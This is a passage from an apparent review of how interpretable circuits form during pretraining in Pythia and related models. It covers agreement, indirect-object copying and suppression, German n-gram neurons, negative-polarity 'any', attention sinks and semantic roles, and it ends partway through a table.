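Similar turnover occurs in other mechanisms, such as induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking at what followed it the first time. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found that the set of heads in Pythia 1B that first passed the test for induction, at about 6 billion tokens, had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.33 with the final set. This may overstate the causal change, because Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, and some heads that lost the induction pattern still contributed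 to the behaviour.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) used interventions on a different task and found three heads in layer 7 that were important at different times. Two heads had helped earlier, but by step 32,000 removing either one improved the result. The number of components needed to recover 80 per cent of the behaviour fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at step 143,000.

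### The final circuit in Pythia 1B

Yao and colleagues reduced the final mechanism in Pythia 1B to 18 MLP neurons and head L13H7. It has three parts:

1. Ten neurons at the subject detect plurals. They are active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular nouns and on words that aren't nouns.
2. L13H7 carries the number to the prediction position. A single direction in its 256-dimensional output accounts for essentially all of its effect on agreement.
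3. Eight neurons at the prediction position adjust the verb. Three favour the correct form and five oppose it. Averaging out all five opposing neurons widens the agreement gap by about 25 per cent.

This circuit is nearly as effective as the whole set of MLP blocks it was drawn from, together with the head. That larger set has about 6,000 times as many neurons, but is only 83 per cent necessary and 88 per cent sufficient. The circuit also works on sentences that played no part in finding it:

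| Sentence type | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" (original type) | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

New subjects and new verbs made little difference, with sufficiency of 82 and 85 per cent. Adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced sufficiency to 42 per cent, so the neurons that adjust the verb may work only directly after a noun phrase. Transfer from short sentences to longer ones was also weak, with sufficiency of only 53 to 59 per cent. Activations from the longer sentence types controlled the verb after "The guard" with sufficiency of 85 to 93 per cent.

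The circuit is small partly because Yao and colleagues left some components out. They excluded the first MLP block because averaging its activations damaged the model's predictions far more than doing the same to a later block. They think this first block may construct the number feature that the circuit transports. They also left out L15H2 and the neurons at the preposition, although both carry some information about number. They chose a few of the candidate neurons by hand and acknowledge that there may be a smaller or more effective circuit.

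### A scaffold for the later circuit?

Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit forms partly by chance, from whatever features happen to be useful for agreement, and then serves as a scaffold for a sparser, more specialised one, but they haven't tested this. The subject neurons persist, which fits the idea, since the new head could use information about number that was already there. But the neurons could also have persisted if the early heads had contributed nothing to the new head's development.

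A direct test would be to retrain the model with L15H7 and L15H2 disabled from the start. If these heads are part of a scaffold, L13H7 should form later or not at all. If they aren't, L13H7 should take over at the same point in training or earlier, because the model would still make agreement errors that L13H7 could correct. The experiment would also have to check whether another head in layer 15 had replaced the disabled ones.

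The evidence is also narrow, because Yao and colleagues studied one grammatical task in English and worked out a full route from subject to verb only for Pythia 1B. They acknowledge as a limitation that they don't explain sparsification or head replacement.

### Which date counts as learning

For Pythia 1B, "learned" could refer to any of these events:

| Criterion | When Pythia 1B meets it |
|---|---|
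| Some heads carry number from the subject to the prediction position | By step 1,000 |
| The model nearly always chooses the right verb | By step 2,000 |
| The final leading head takes the lead | Between steps 8,000 and 18,000 |
| That head is within a tenth of its final strength | After step 50,000 |

Studies that measure only behaviour have the same problem, as Liu, Sun and colleagues' two kinds of threshold showed. Evanson and colleagues compared three kinds of agreement in their GPT-2 models. With a fixed accuracy threshold of 55 per cent, 46 of the 48 models learned agreement in simple sentences first, then in questions, then across relative clauses. But when the researchers counted a skill as learned once a model reached 90 per cent of its own final accuracy, agreement in simple sentences was among the last of the 64 skills they ranked. They also say that their experiment can't separate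 frequency from complexity as causes of the order.

If a researcher had patched the residual stream of Pythia 1B at step 5,000, at the prediction position between layers 13 and 15, the effect on agreement would have been well below its final level, because most of the information about number still arrived through layer 15. The researcher might have concluded that the model was slow to learn agreement, even though it was already choosing the right verb. Something similar could explain part of the delay that Kumon and Yanaka found for pseudo-clefts. Plotting the model's accuracy on each construction next to the patching effects would show whether the model learned pseudo-clefts late or only settled late on its final way of processing them.

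The ten runs of Pythia 410M also show how much these dates can vary when frequency stays the same. All ten drew on the same text, so agreement was about equally common in each. They all scored at least 88.5 per cent by step 2,000, yet at step 18,000 some needed only 14 subject neurons and one still needed 178. Construction frequency can't explain that difference. It might still determine when the correct behaviour appears, but the date of the final mechanism depends heavily on chance. In a comparison of two constructions in a single run, like the one in Pythia 1B, this variation could therefore be mistaken for an effect of frequency. Repeating that comparison on the PolyPythias checkpoints would show whether the mechanism for the rarer construction consistently forms later.

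## Indirect objects: copying forms before suppression

In the agreement study, the model kept choosing the right verb while one attention head took over from another. Pythia models learn less smoothly to tell apart two people in a sentence. For a short time early in training, some of their attention heads push them towards the wrong person, and the head that does most to correct this becomes active only later. Copying could form before suppression because of frequency, if copying a name helps predict ordinary text more often than suppressing one does. It could also form first because suppression is useless until the model has learned to copy.

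### The task and the finished circuit

In the indirect-object task, the model must finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers usually score it by the logit difference:

$$LD = \ell(\text{Mary}) - \ell(\text{John})$$

A logit, $\ell$, is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" equals the log-odds of "Mary" against "John", so a difference of 3 means that "Mary" is about 20 times as likely.

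Tigges and colleagues worked out the finished circuit in Pythia 160M, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. It has three steps:

1. At the second "John", induction heads (L4H6, L4H11 and L5H0) detect that the name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (L6H6, L7H2 and L7H9) bring this information to the last word, "to", where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. At the last word, four name-mover heads (L8H2, L8H10, L9H4 and L10H7) copy "Mary" to the output, and a copy-suppression head (L8H9) lowers the score of "John".

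A copy-suppression head lowers the score of a word that appears earlier in the text and that previous layers have made likely. In GPT-2 Small, where researchers first described this circuit, such heads lower the correct name's score, which makes the model worse at the task. In Pythia, head L8H9 improves performance by lowering the repeated name's score.

### Four tasks across model sizes

Tigges and colleagues included this circuit in the first broad study of how circuits develop during pretraining, which followed four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training. Besides indirect objects, they tested subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns ("So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" → "he") and a "greater-than" task, in which "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" must be continued with a number above 32. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion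 parameters. In larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, they measured only performance.

They also scored how well the heads in each circuit performed their functions. For a name mover, they calculated what the head would write to the output if it attended only to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the top five predictions. For a copy-suppression head, they disabled everything the head does except lower the probability of words that were already likely, then measured how much of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

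Abilities appeared after similar amounts of text in models of very different sizes. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens (about step 1,000), and the models succeeded at the greater-than task immediately afterward. Name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before the models learned to identify indirect objects or at the same time. Copy-suppression heads emerged over about the same period, but at more variable speeds. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the indirect-object task fastest. The larger models, with 6.9 and 12 billion, learned it at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter model, and the 70-million-parameter model never learned it.

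Individual heads changed roles, as they did in the agreement circuit. L4H6 in Pythia 160M began to act as a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. But the expected types of head still produced most of the relevant effect at each step of the circuit, above 70 per cent for the last step and generally above 50 per cent for the other two. Tigges and colleagues conclude that an analysis of a finished model may also hold for other points in training, but their measurements start only after the circuit is complete.

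### What the equal token counts show

Tigges and colleagues see the similar timing as evidence for the quantization model, in which models learn the skills they use most often first. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so a given task came up equally often for each model, which could explain why they learned it at about the same time.

The timing suggests that something the models share matters more than their size. But besides the data, they share its order and the batch size, so two models trained on the same number of tokens have also received the same number of updates and are at the same point in their learning rate schedule.

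Changing the batch size would test whether learning depends on the number of tokens or the number of steps. With half-size batches, a model would need twice as many steps to learn the task if tokens are what matter, but the same number of steps, and so half the text, if steps are. For patterns that occur many times in every batch, the simple model of Adam described earlier predicts that the number of steps would stay close to the same.

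Even if the amount of training text determines when a model learns each skill, difficulty could produce the same timing as frequency, as long as difficulty depends little on model size. Testing the quantization model would require counting how often each of the four skills is needed in text and comparing the counts with the order of learning, which Tigges and colleagues did not do.

### A period of worse-than-chance answers

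Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the period before the circuit is complete. They measured how often each model gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated one, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy began near this level, fell well below it and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. It was lowest at step 2,000 in Pythia 160M (31.7 per cent) and Pythia 410M (29.3 per cent), and at step 1,000 in Pythia 1B (36.3 per cent).

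The models were getting better at predicting text in general during this time, so the loss alone would not have revealed the problem. On a fixed sample from the Pile, the loss of Pythia 160M fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

At the low point, the model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 per cent and the correct name 1.2 per cent, and on nearly 99 per cent of the prompts its top prediction was neither name. The dip therefore reflects a preference between two unlikely words rather than a confident answer of "John".

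The dip is very consistent across training runs, though. Dahiya and Blondin checked nine PolyPythias runs of the 160M model, three with a different random seed, three with different starting parameters and three with a different order of training text. All nine fell below chance, with low points between 14.7 and 36.3 per cent, so the dip doesn't depend on the order in which the released models were trained on the Pile. It also occurred with new names and new templates (34.2 per cent), and with two-token names, where the model favoured the correct name on only 7.5 per cent of prompts. On 34 sentences that the researchers wrote by hand with more varied syntax, the 160M model got only one right.

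### The second mention changes its role

To find where in the sentence the error arises, Dahiya and Blondin patched the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia 160M, using activations from a sentence with a third name in that place ("Mary and John ... Alice gave a drink to"). At the low point, the patch raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200, so the model slightly preferred the correct name. At the end of training, the same patch lowered it from +3.790 to −0.333. The computation at the second "John" therefore hurts the model's answer early in training, but the model needs it later to prefer the correct name.

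A patch with a random vector of the same length gave almost identical results, +0.920 and −4.126. This shows that the improvement comes from destroying the information at the second "John", and not from bringing in "Alice". The researchers also inserted random vectors at three other positions:

| Position of the random vector | Effect at the low point | Effect at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
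| First "John" | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Second "John" | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| "Mary" | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Word after the first "John" | −0.815 | −4.450 |

Only the second "John" changes sign. The last row, the word after the first "John", was meant as a control, but the finished circuit depends on that word because induction heads find an earlier occurrence of a word through the token that followed it. That probably explains why damage there does as much harm as damage at the second "John".

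### The heads that copy the repeated name

Patching the whole stream at one position doesn't identify the components responsible. Dahiya and Blondin therefore replaced each head's output in turn and selected the heads whose replacement made the correct name more likely and improved its lead over the other names. They selected 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M, 17 of 384 in Pythia 410M and 22 of 128 in Pythia 1B. They then tested each model's selected heads together on new names and templates, replacing each head's output at the last word of the sentence with its average over sentences in which no name is repeated. The logit difference rose by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model.

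Since they selected heads whose removal helps, it isn't surprising that removing them together helps too. To test whether similar heads would do the same, they compared the 160M set with 200 other sets from the same layers, matched on how the heads attend to the names and what they write. On the sentences used for this comparison, removing the selected set improved the logit difference by 1.092, while removing any of the matched sets improved it by at most 0.056. The result was weaker in a second 160M model, which they used because it has checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. Removing the selected set there improved the logit difference by 0.319, compared with 0.316 for the best matched set.

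A second experiment shows more directly that these heads copy names. The researchers left the sentence unchanged but replaced the information the selected heads received from the first "John" with what they would have received if the other name had been there. The heads then supported the substituted name, whereas they should have kept supporting "John" if they responded only to the repetition. In Pythia 160M, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.025 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.257. The larger models showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

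The early preference for "John" may therefore arise simply because the heads copy names that occur in the text, and "John" occurs twice. Dahiya and Blondin found that two mentions together raised the name's logit by less than the sum of what each contributed alone, so the model was not giving the name an extra boost for being repeated. They also found a direction in the activations that distinguishes repeated names from new ones. Removing it lowered accuracy from 31.7 to as low as 23.0 per cent, so this information seems to have been slightly helpful already.

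Some of the harmful heads become useful later. Five of the 21 in Pythia 160M belong to the finished circuit that Tigges and colleagues described, compared with about two expected by chance. L8H2 and L10H7 become name movers, L4H6 and L4H11 become induction heads, and L6H6 becomes an S-inhibition head. L4H6 also began to act as a name mover at about 4 billion tokens, almost exactly when accuracy was lowest. A head that copies names can harm the model when nothing steers it towards the right name, and help once S-inhibition heads do. Dahiya and Blondin also report that the harmful set as a whole eventually becomes helpful in this model.

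### The suppressing head

Dahiya and Blondin searched the finished models for the head that does most to correct the error, which they took to be the one whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. In Pythia 160M this was L8H9, the copy-suppression head that Tigges and colleagues had identified with different methods. Dahiya and Blondin then measured this head at earlier points in training. The first measure below is the share of its attention from the last word that goes to the second "John". The second is its output's direct effect on the logit of "John".

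| Step | Attention to second "John" | Direct effect on "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.7% | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (low point) | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.220 |

The head was nearly inactive when the model was most often wrong and became active within the next 1,000 steps, as accuracy recovered. The corresponding head in Pythia 410M also became active between steps 2,000 and 3,000. For Pythia 1B, the researchers measured the head only at the low point in accuracy and at the end of training, so we know it developed after step 1,000 but not when.

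Tracing one head doesn't show when suppression as a whole began, because other heads could have suppressed "John" earlier. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing a set of copying heads with a set of 15 suppressing heads in their 160M model with frequent checkpoints. The copying heads were already measurably harmful at step 1,800, while the suppressing heads were first measurably helpful at step 6,000. But the researchers chose the suppressing heads from the finished model, so this test would also miss early suppressors that later changed roles.

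### Transplanting the finished head

In the most informative experiment, Dahiya and Blondin copied the suppressing head's parameters from the end of training into the same head at the low point. They changed nothing else, and the early model then ran normally.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| After the transplant | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
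| At the end of training | +3.790 | +3.093 | +3.226 |
| Share of the total improvement recovered | 35% | 68% | 41% |
| Accuracy after the transplant | 69% | 89% | 81% |
| Share recovered by transplanting eight other heads | −5% | 11% | 6% |

Transplanting one head out of 144 moved the 160M model from clearly preferring the wrong name to clearly preferring the right one. The last row shows that finished heads don't generally have this effect. In Pythia 410M, also transplanting the eight heads that most strongly promote the correct name raised the recovered share from 68 to 88 per cent.

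The finished head worked when transplanted into the early model, which indicates that much of the information it needs from earlier layers was already available by the low point. The transplant produced only part of the improvement, perhaps because some of that information was still incomplete or because other heads had not yet developed.

The head had to learn to do something different rather than do its early job more strongly. When the researchers multiplied the early head's output by 16, accuracy in the 160M model rose only from 31.7 to 36.3 per cent.

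So the finished circuit can differ from the one the model used earlier in training. At step 2,000, the 160M model's preference came largely from copying heads that nothing yet suppressed, but someone who knew only the finished model might assume it came from a weak version of the final circuit.

It is less certain that suppression explains the recovery. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the suppressing head's output in the finished models with an average, accuracy was still 78 per cent in the 160M model, 90 per cent in the 410M model and 99 per cent in the 1B model. In Pythia 1B, then, the head strengthens the preference for the correct name, but accuracy hardly depends on it. The transplant shows that suppression would have been enough to bring accuracy above chance, but other changes, such as better steering of the copying heads, may also have done so. Disabling the suppressing head at each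 checkpoint around the recovery would show how much of the recovery depends on it.

### Other models and tasks

The evidence from other models is weaker, because Dahiya and Blondin didn't repeat the full set of experiments on them. Patching the second mention had the same early and late effects in Pythia 6.9B and 12B as in the smaller models. In two GPT-2 models trained independently at Stanford, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first MLP block with its output on a sentence without the repetition. This increased the logit difference by 1.123 and 1.472 at step 1,500, but reduced it by 4.081 and 4.607 at the end of training. In each model, the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect at step 1,500. That head differed between the models, so the order of events was more consistent than which head suppressed the name.

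In OLMo-1B, an open model from another family, accuracy was 43.7 per cent at an early checkpoint, after 1,000 steps and 4 billion tokens. Patching the second mention at that checkpoint improved the logit difference by 0.045, a tiny but statistically clear effect. At the end of training, the same patch reduced it by 5.137. OLMo trains on about twice as much text per step as Pythia, so locating OLMo's low point with more checkpoints would give some evidence on whether tokens or steps matter, although the two models also differ in their training data.

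The greater-than task shows a similar change of sign. In all three main Pythia models, patching the last two digits of the starting year with those of a different year helped performance slightly at step 1,000 and hurt it a great deal at the end of training. This is probably because an early model copies the starting year. After "from the year 1723 to the year 17", copying gives "23", which is wrong because the answer must be greater than 23. But the 410M model was already slightly above chance at step 1,000, so information about the starting year can hurt a model's answers without making them worse than guesses.

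Dahiya and Blondin found a deeper dip in a task where the model reads the capitals of two countries and must then repeat the first one. Accuracy fell from 57 per cent at step 512 to 8 per cent at step 3,000, then rose to 92 per cent. They didn't test whether copying heads cause this dip. Not every task shows this kind of reversal. For subject-verb agreement, patching the distractor noun had a small positive effect throughout training.

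### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying develops before suppression, but mention two possibilities. Copying may be a prerequisite, because suppression is useful only when the model would otherwise be likely to predict a wrong name. Or the training data may set the order.

The explanation that copying is a prerequisite for suppression follows naturally from how models learn. If a wrong token has probability $p$, lowering its logit by a small amount $\delta$ reduces the loss by about $p\delta$. Suppose a model that hasn't learned to copy names gives a repeated name such as "John" a probability of 0.0001. At the low point in Pythia 160M, the repeated name has a probability of 0.0238, so lowering its logit by the same amount reduces the loss about 238 times as much. L8H9 became active quickly after step 2,000, which fits this account.

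The second explanation is that copying forms first because it helps predict text more often. Presumably, a person mentioned twice in a passage is likely to be mentioned again, and sentences that rule out the repeated name are less common. In the formula for indirect evidence, the common pattern would then have a negative overlap with the rare one, so learning the common pattern would temporarily make the model worse at the rare one. Nobody has counted the two patterns in the Pile, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

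Dahiya and Blondin did vary the frequency of the task. They trained small eight-layer models on Wikipedia text, replacing a fixed share of the training sequences with indirect-object sentences. They tested the models on names from those sentences and on names that did not appear in them.

| Share of task sequences | Lowest accuracy after the start, new names | Final accuracy, new names | Final accuracy, familiar names |
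|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Remains below chance | 28% | 22% |
| 5% | 46% | 90% | 100% |
| 15% | 47% | 91% | 100% |
| 30% | No dip below chance | 76% | 100% |

The dip disappears when 30 per cent of the sequences are task sentences, so frequency clearly affects it. The data may therefore set the order in which copying and suppression form, but this result doesn't establish that. Dahiya and Blondin measured only accuracy in these models, so we don't know whether, at the highest rate, suppression formed before copying, soon after it, or not at all. The model trained at that rate did worse on new names than the models trained on fewer task sentences, so it may have learned a different solution that depended more on the names it had seen. The dips at 5 and 15 per cent are also shallow. On 300 test sentences, an accuracy of 46 per cent is only about 1.5 standard errors below chance, although the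 dip recurred with all three random seeds.

They also trained tiny models on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98 per cent of the examples, the model had to copy the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the model had to give the middle one instead. Accuracy on this rarer rule dipped in all ten runs. It was almost bound to, because a model that always copies the last symbol scores zero on that rule, while random guessing scores 1 or 2 per cent. None of the runs made the middle-symbol rule the more common one, which would have been a better test of whether frequency sets the order.

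Finally, they trained two small models on ordinary web text alone. Both came to prefer the repeated name on average, and patching its second mention improved the logit difference at 110 of 111 checkpoints. One model slightly preferred the correct name by the end of its 200,000 steps, while the other still preferred the wrong one after 105,000. So a harmful response to repetition can last for most of training without effective suppression developing. If copying is a prerequisite for suppression, it isn't sufficient. The models may have been too small, since Pythia 70M didn't learn the task either, or their training text may have rewarded suppressing names too little.

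### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Both explanations could be partly right. Frequency might determine when copying forms, and suppression might be unable to form until copying has. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to change when copying forms without changing how often suppression would help predict the training text.

Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same text and disable the copying heads in one of them for the first several thousand steps. If suppression depends on copying, it should form later in that model, by about the length of the delay. If its timing depends only on the data, it should form at about the same point in both. The researchers would have to search for copying heads throughout training, because other heads might start copying instead. They would also need to measure suppression on sentences where they had artificially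 made the wrong name likely, because a working suppressor could otherwise look inactive when it had nothing to suppress.

A second pair of models would be trained with copying intact, but on different numbers of sentences in which the repeated name is wrong. If the data determines the order, suppression should form first once such sentences are common enough. If suppression depends on copying, more of these sentences might shorten the gap between the two but should never reverse their order.

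Researchers could also try to make suppression form early by transplanting fully formed copying heads into Pythia 160M at step 1,000 and continuing training on the original text. If suppression forms late only because the model has nothing to suppress earlier, L8H9 or another head should start suppressing before step 2,000. If suppression still began only between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the delay would need another explanation.

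## German word sequences and "any": mechanisms assembled in stages

In the indirect-object task, suppression may form late because there is nothing to suppress until the model has learned to copy. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found a circuit whose parts could form independently. Early in the training of Pythia 70M, one neuron learned to detect German text while other neurons learned to continue common German sequences. Over tens of thousands of later steps, the second part came to depend on the first, but the model hardly got better at predicting the sequences. The frequency of German in the training text might explain when the parts form, but it is harder to see how it could explain why one came to depend on the other.

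### The German neuron

Quirke and colleagues recorded each neuron's activations on the Pile's German and English text from the European Parliament. They then tested how well each neuron alone could tell the two languages apart, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The most important detector was neuron 669 in layer 3, or L3N669. They disabled it by fixing its activation at its average on English text, which raised the fully trained model's loss on German text by more than 10 per cent.

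The neuron L3N669 raises the scores of common German words directly. It also allows neurons in later layers to continue particular German trigrams (sequences of three tokens). To isolate the direct effect, the researchers disabled the neuron while holding all later layers at their ordinary activations. They then did the reverse to isolate the indirect effect. They collected 189 trigrams that relied heavily on the indirect effect and tested each after 20 random tokens drawn from the 100 most frequent in German, so that the prompts looked German but contained no other clues.

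The study dates events by checkpoint number. Assuming that the numbering starts from zero, the order was:

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| About 512 | The model learns nearly all the trigrams, and L3N669 begins to detect German |
| 3,000 | L3N669 reaches an F1 score of 0.9 |
| 10,000 | Disabling L3N669 raises the loss on German text by only 0.4 per cent |
| 20,000 | L3N669 reaches an F1 score of 0.97, and the trigrams are only starting to depend on it |
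| 90,000 | Disabling L3N669 raises the loss on German text by more than 10 per cent |
| End of training | Disabling L3N669 more than doubles the loss on the trigrams |

L3N669 was one of 229 neurons that reached an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point. Most of them became good detectors around step 512 but no longer were by about step 5,000. Disabling them one at a time usually had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language, so Quirke and colleagues wonder why the model learned them at all. One possible answer is redundancy, since disabling one neuron would have little effect if many others also detect German. Disabling all of them together at step 512 would test this.

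Word frequency may explain why the detectors form so early. Around this time, a model's predictions mostly follow the frequencies of single words, which differ greatly between German and English. A neuron that signals German lets the model switch from one set of frequencies to the other. This fits the direct effect of L3N669, which promotes common German words and leaves common English ones almost unchanged.

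### A connection with no visible benefit

The loss on the trigrams fell sharply around step 512 and only slightly afterwards, even as the trigrams came to depend on L3N669. This is puzzling because training favours changes that reduce the loss. Quirke and colleagues suggest the benefit may appear on other text. Neurons often respond to several unrelated patterns, so those that continue a German trigram may also activate wrongly on text in another language. Making them depend on a German detector would prevent this. The trigram test couldn't show such a benefit because every prompt in it looked German.

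They didn't test this explanation, but one could do so by switching L3N669 on during English text while blocking its direct effect on the output. If the explanation is right, the trigram neurons should respond more often and the loss on English should rise. If neither happens, training may have drifted from one solution to another that predicts German equally well.

The choice of trigrams also exaggerates the change. The researchers selected sequences for which the finished model relies on L3N669, so some increase in dependence was almost guaranteed. The increase on ordinary German text, from 0.4 to over 10 per cent, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that choice.

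If the connection prevents mistakes on other text, it is more useful the more often that text activates the trigram neurons. A trigram's own frequency could then predict when the model learns the trigram, but not when the trigram comes to depend on the German neuron. Quirke and colleagues used frequency to build their prompts and to check which words L3N669 promotes, but they didn't compare the trigrams' frequencies with when the model learned them.

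That comparison would be a good test of the stronger frequency hypothesis, because the trigrams are all the same length and so are probably closer in difficulty than embedded questions and pseudo-clefts. The released checkpoints are too far apart for this test. The model learned almost all the trigrams at about the same point, and there are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. However, retraining a model of this size with more frequent checkpoints takes little compute.

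The learning rate may also have contributed to the sudden transition. In Pythia, it rises gradually at the start of training, and the model acquired much of its general ability in both languages during this warm-up. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that the transition could be a side effect of the warm-up. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes versions of Pythia 14M and 70M trained with the warm-up extended to 14,300 steps to isolate its effect. Repeating the German experiments on the 70M version would show whether a longer warm-up changes when the transition occurs.

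According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, researchers later found neurons in Meta's OPT models that seem dedicated to specific word sequences, with more of these neurons in larger models. Researchers also found circuits for two-token sequences in Pythia. These findings make it less likely that the trigram neurons are peculiar to one small model, but they don't explain the late connection.

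### Direct routes first, intermediate stops later

The German circuit gained a connection between two existing parts. In Pythia 1B, Arora and colleagues found mechanisms that gained extra stops along the route from one word to another. One of these mechanisms handles "any", which normally needs a licensing context such as negation:

- **No** athlete that loved the ministers has landed → "any"
- **The** athlete that loved the ministers has landed → "some"

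The other handles a filler-gap dependency. The task has "subj" in its name, but the gap in the example is the object of a preposition:

- My friend reported **who** the uncle forged the painting with the help of → "."
- My friend reported **that** the uncle forged the painting with the help of → "him"

Arora and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) at every layer and at the main positions in the sentence, each time training a direction on 400 pairs and testing it on 100 others. By repeating this at successive checkpoints, they found where the information was at each stage of training.

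| Step | Positions that matter for "any" | Positions that matter for the filler-gap sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | "No" and "landed" | None reported yet |
| 2,000 | "has" added | "who", the next "the", and "of" |
| 3,000 | "that" added | No change reported |
| After 10,000 | No change reported | "forged" added |

At step 1,000, swapping the information at "No" changed the prediction in every layer except the last. The information must therefore have stayed at "No" until near the end, then moved straight to "landed". At step 2,000, the swap at "No" changed the prediction only in the early layers, while a swap at "has" changed it in the middle ones. Later layers had evidently stopped relying on "No", so the route through "has" had replaced the direct one. In the finished model, the information moves from "No" to "that", then to "has", and finally to "landed".

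Arora and colleagues don't explain why the model adds these stops. One possibility is that whether a clause is negative helps to predict many words besides "any", so the model gathers this information at "has" to predict those words and then copies it to "landed". The agreement circuit changed similarly when its main head began to get some information about number from the preposition rather than the subject.

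The study doesn't relate either timetable to how often the two patterns occur. A subject like "no athlete that loved the ministers" is probably rare, yet the model began to respond to it by step 1,000. It could have done so with a cruder rule, that "any" is more likely after "no" anywhere in the text. That rule depends on how often the two words occur near each other, so frequency could well explain why the model responded so early. The sentence "The athlete that loved no ministers has landed" would test for this rule, because the negation is in the wrong place to license "any". If the model favoured "any" there at step 1,000 but not at step 3,000, the intermediate stops would probably belong to a more grammatical mechanism that replaced the crude rule.

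Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns both mechanisms in discrete stages, not gradually. Their evidence is stronger for where the information goes than for how suddenly each position becomes important. Adjacent Pythia checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart at this point in training, so a position that became important gradually, over hundreds of steps, could seem to join the mechanism abruptly.

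### Gradual or sudden?

Under the quantization model, each skill should arrive suddenly. Quirke and colleagues found that the mechanism started forming suddenly but its parts connected gradually. They take this as complicating the model, not refuting it. Newer studies also disagree, partly because they measure different things.

Xu measured how much attention induction heads give to the token they should copy from, relative to evenly spread attention. For the leading induction head in Pythia 1B, this ratio was 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000. In a separate check, the highest ratio for any head was already 125 at step 1,000, so most of the change probably happened between steps 512 and 1,000, where Pythia has no checkpoints. The leading head's outputs had already become much more varied by step 256, before it showed the induction pattern, so some preparation came before the seemingly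 sudden change in its attention.

Attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token, whatever it is, developed differently. In Pythia 1B, their share of all heads rose from 11 per cent at 6 billion tokens to 46 per cent at 80 billion and 58 per cent at the end of training. In OLMo 1B, it jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between two checkpoints Xu examined. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but those checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, nearly half the length of Pythia's entire training.

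Xu reports that OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its parameters, were trained on the same data. If so, the data alone can't determine how sharply sinks form, because their share rose more gradually in OLMoE than in OLMo 1B. The two runs also differ in batch size, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

Sinks also fit poorly with a simple frequency account. Every text has a first token, yet it took 264 billion training tokens for half of the heads in OLMo to become sinks, whereas induction heads had formed by 23 billion. The quantization model can accommodate this if sinks reduce the loss very little, since it ranks skills by usefulness, not frequency alone.

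However, a head's attention pattern doesn't reliably show when the model starts to depend on that head. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that disabling OLMo's sink heads at step 1,000 clearly reduced accuracy, although they hardly attended to the first token yet. In Pythia at step 512, the previous-token heads already attended to the previous token, but the model didn't yet depend on them. The OLMo heads may have had a different function at the time. Xu found that three early induction heads in Pythia later became sinks, and that disabling them together hurt induction early in training but not at the end.

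### Semantic roles and their frequencies

*Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) makes the clearest recent claim that mechanisms form gradually. A semantic role is the part that a phrase plays in an event. "The courier delivered the package to the" is completed by a goal, such as "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" is completed by an instrument, such as "truck". At each checkpoint of Pythia 1B, the researchers kept the 200 connections with the greatest estimated effect on such predictions.

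Aljaafari and colleagues then looked for a point at which the effect suddenly became concentrated in fewer components. For time phrases, the best estimate was step 5,000, with a confidence interval from step 128 to step 114,000. They take such wide intervals as evidence against a sudden change, but the method may just be unable to locate one. For instruments, the estimate of step 50,000 lies outside its own interval, which ends at step 10,000. The smooth curves for circuit size and connection density are better evidence of gradual change.

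The study is more useful on frequency because it includes counts from Pythia's own training corpus. The researchers counted the phrases that introduce each role, such as "to the", in about 50 million tokens of the Pile. They found no significant correlation between these counts and the structure of the finished circuits, but they didn't compare the counts with when the circuits settled. The study gives the counts and settling times for all eight roles. A circuit had "settled" once its 20 most important components began to stay largely the same from one checkpoint to the next.

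| Role | Phrases per million tokens | Step at which the circuit settled |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 5,499 | 128 |
| Time | 5,452 | 5,000 |
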